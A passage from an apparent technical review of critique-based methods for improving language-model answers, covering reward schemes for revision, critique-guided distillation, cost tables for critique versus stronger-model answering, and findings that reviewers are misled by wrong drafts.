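|---|---|---|---|---|
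| Untrained | 45.3 | 45.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Reward for a right revision only | 44.9 | 45.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Full reward based on both answers | 46.6 | 53.0 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Same, plus a model that picks the final answer | 46.6 | 55.6 | 13.5 | 4.6 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the actor change its answers more often, with no net benefit. The full reward tripled the rate at which wrong answers were corrected and cut the rate at which right answers were spoiled by more than a third. The failure rate above which feedback helps more than it hurts fell from about 54% to 19%, so this actor could benefit from feedback even if most of its first answers were right.

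The last row has the highest accuracy but also the most spoiled answers. This version adds a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. Part of the benefit may come from making another attempt at the question. The version without this model is better for a user who cares most about keeping right answers. The messages came from templates that contained no arguments, so the experiment doesn't show how well the actor would resist a detailed but false critique.

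Another approach is to use critique during training so that the actor doesn't need it later. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from the weakness in distillation that Liu, Lou and colleagues found: a teacher becomes less reliable as it continues from a student's text. On problems that the teacher could usually solve, its accuracy fell from 82% to 29% as it continued from longer portions of a student's wrong solution. When the student's solution was right, the teacher's accuracy stayed at 93% or higher at every length. This is good evidence that mistakes, rather than unfamiliar text, mislead a strong model. The teacher could still recognize the mistakes, since 73% to 81% of the errors it reported were real.

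The method uses this ability in four steps:

1. The teacher reads a wrong solution along with the correct answer, and lists the errors with short fixes.
2. The student keeps its text up to the paragraph with the last error and rewrites the rest while looking at the critique.
3. The teacher scores each token of the rewrite, also with the critique in view.
4. The student learns from these scores without seeing the critique.

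Because the student writes the corrected text itself, it trains on text close to what it would normally produce. Over six mathematics tests, a 1.7B student averaged 34.1% before training, 50.1% after ordinary distillation and 54.7% with this method. The corresponding averages for a 0.6B student were 16.4%, 34.8% and 38.9%. When the teacher wrote the corrected part instead, the 1.7B student's average fell by 0.7 points, barely more than the variation between runs. Training on another model's text therefore seems to be a small disadvantage here, although the teacher and student came from the same model family.

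With this method, the finished student works alone, so no critic can make its answers worse. Training used 42% as much compute as ordinary distillation because the student reached its best result sooner. However, the method requires known answers, and the students' scores on programming tests fell slightly.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained models on answers revised after critique. They used critique only when every first attempt was wrong, and limited how many revisions they trained on because too many shifted the model's distribution and hurt its performance. They report large gains, but when the distillation researchers tried the method on their own small students, the average score fell by about 2 points. The method's benefits may depend on the model and the training recipe.

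### Letting the stronger model answer

If the critic is better than the actor, it may be best to have the critic answer the question. In all nine of Chen's pairs of open models, the critic's listed standalone score is higher than the actor's best score with critique. Many of the listed scores are doubtful, but the GPQA scores at least belong to the right test, and the gaps on it are 7.9, 11.1 and 25.1 points.

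The stronger model can also write less by answering directly than by critiquing. Chen's critiques were 30% to 50% shorter than the actor's answers, so four rounds of critiques contain as much text as 2 to 2.8 answers. One direct answer is shorter than that if the stronger model's answers are about as long as the actor's.

For a shorter loop, the comparison depends on prices. Suppose an answer costs 1 unit from the actor or 10 from the stronger model, and a critique costs 6.

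| Method | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Actor alone | 1 |
| Actor, with critique and revision on 20% of tasks | 2.4 |
| Actor, with the stronger model answering 20% of tasks | 3 |
| One round of critique on every task | 8 |
| Stronger model alone | 10 |
| Two rounds of critique on every task | 15 |

If a gate can reliably identify the hard tasks, having the stronger model answer them costs only slightly more than having it critique the weaker model's answers, and the weaker model can't mishandle its advice. Pilots by Jin, Du and colleagues showed that this kind of selective use can also work better than using the stronger model on every task.

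The stronger model should usually answer without seeing the weaker one's draft. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), one model reviewed another's answer and then gave its own. On questions that only the reviewer could answer alone, it was still right just 61% of the time after reading the other model's wrong answer. Asking it to write its own answer first didn't help, and it was then right 55% of the time. Ning and colleagues also found that a weak draft rarely helped a stronger model on multiple-choice questions.

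With the same two calls, each model can answer separately and a small selector can choose between the answers. The selector in that study used signs such as each model's confidence, the length of each answer and whether the answers agreed. In a tie, it chose the stronger model's answer.

The stronger model can't always replace the actor. The actor may be the only one with access to private records, it may have to run on a device without a connection, or the purpose may be to train it. The critic may also be good at finding faults but unable to do the task itself, as when a small trained critic checks a much larger model. If the actor is already the best model available, the realistic choices are to run it alone, give it evidence from tests or tools, or use a critic that has passed a pilot with that actor.
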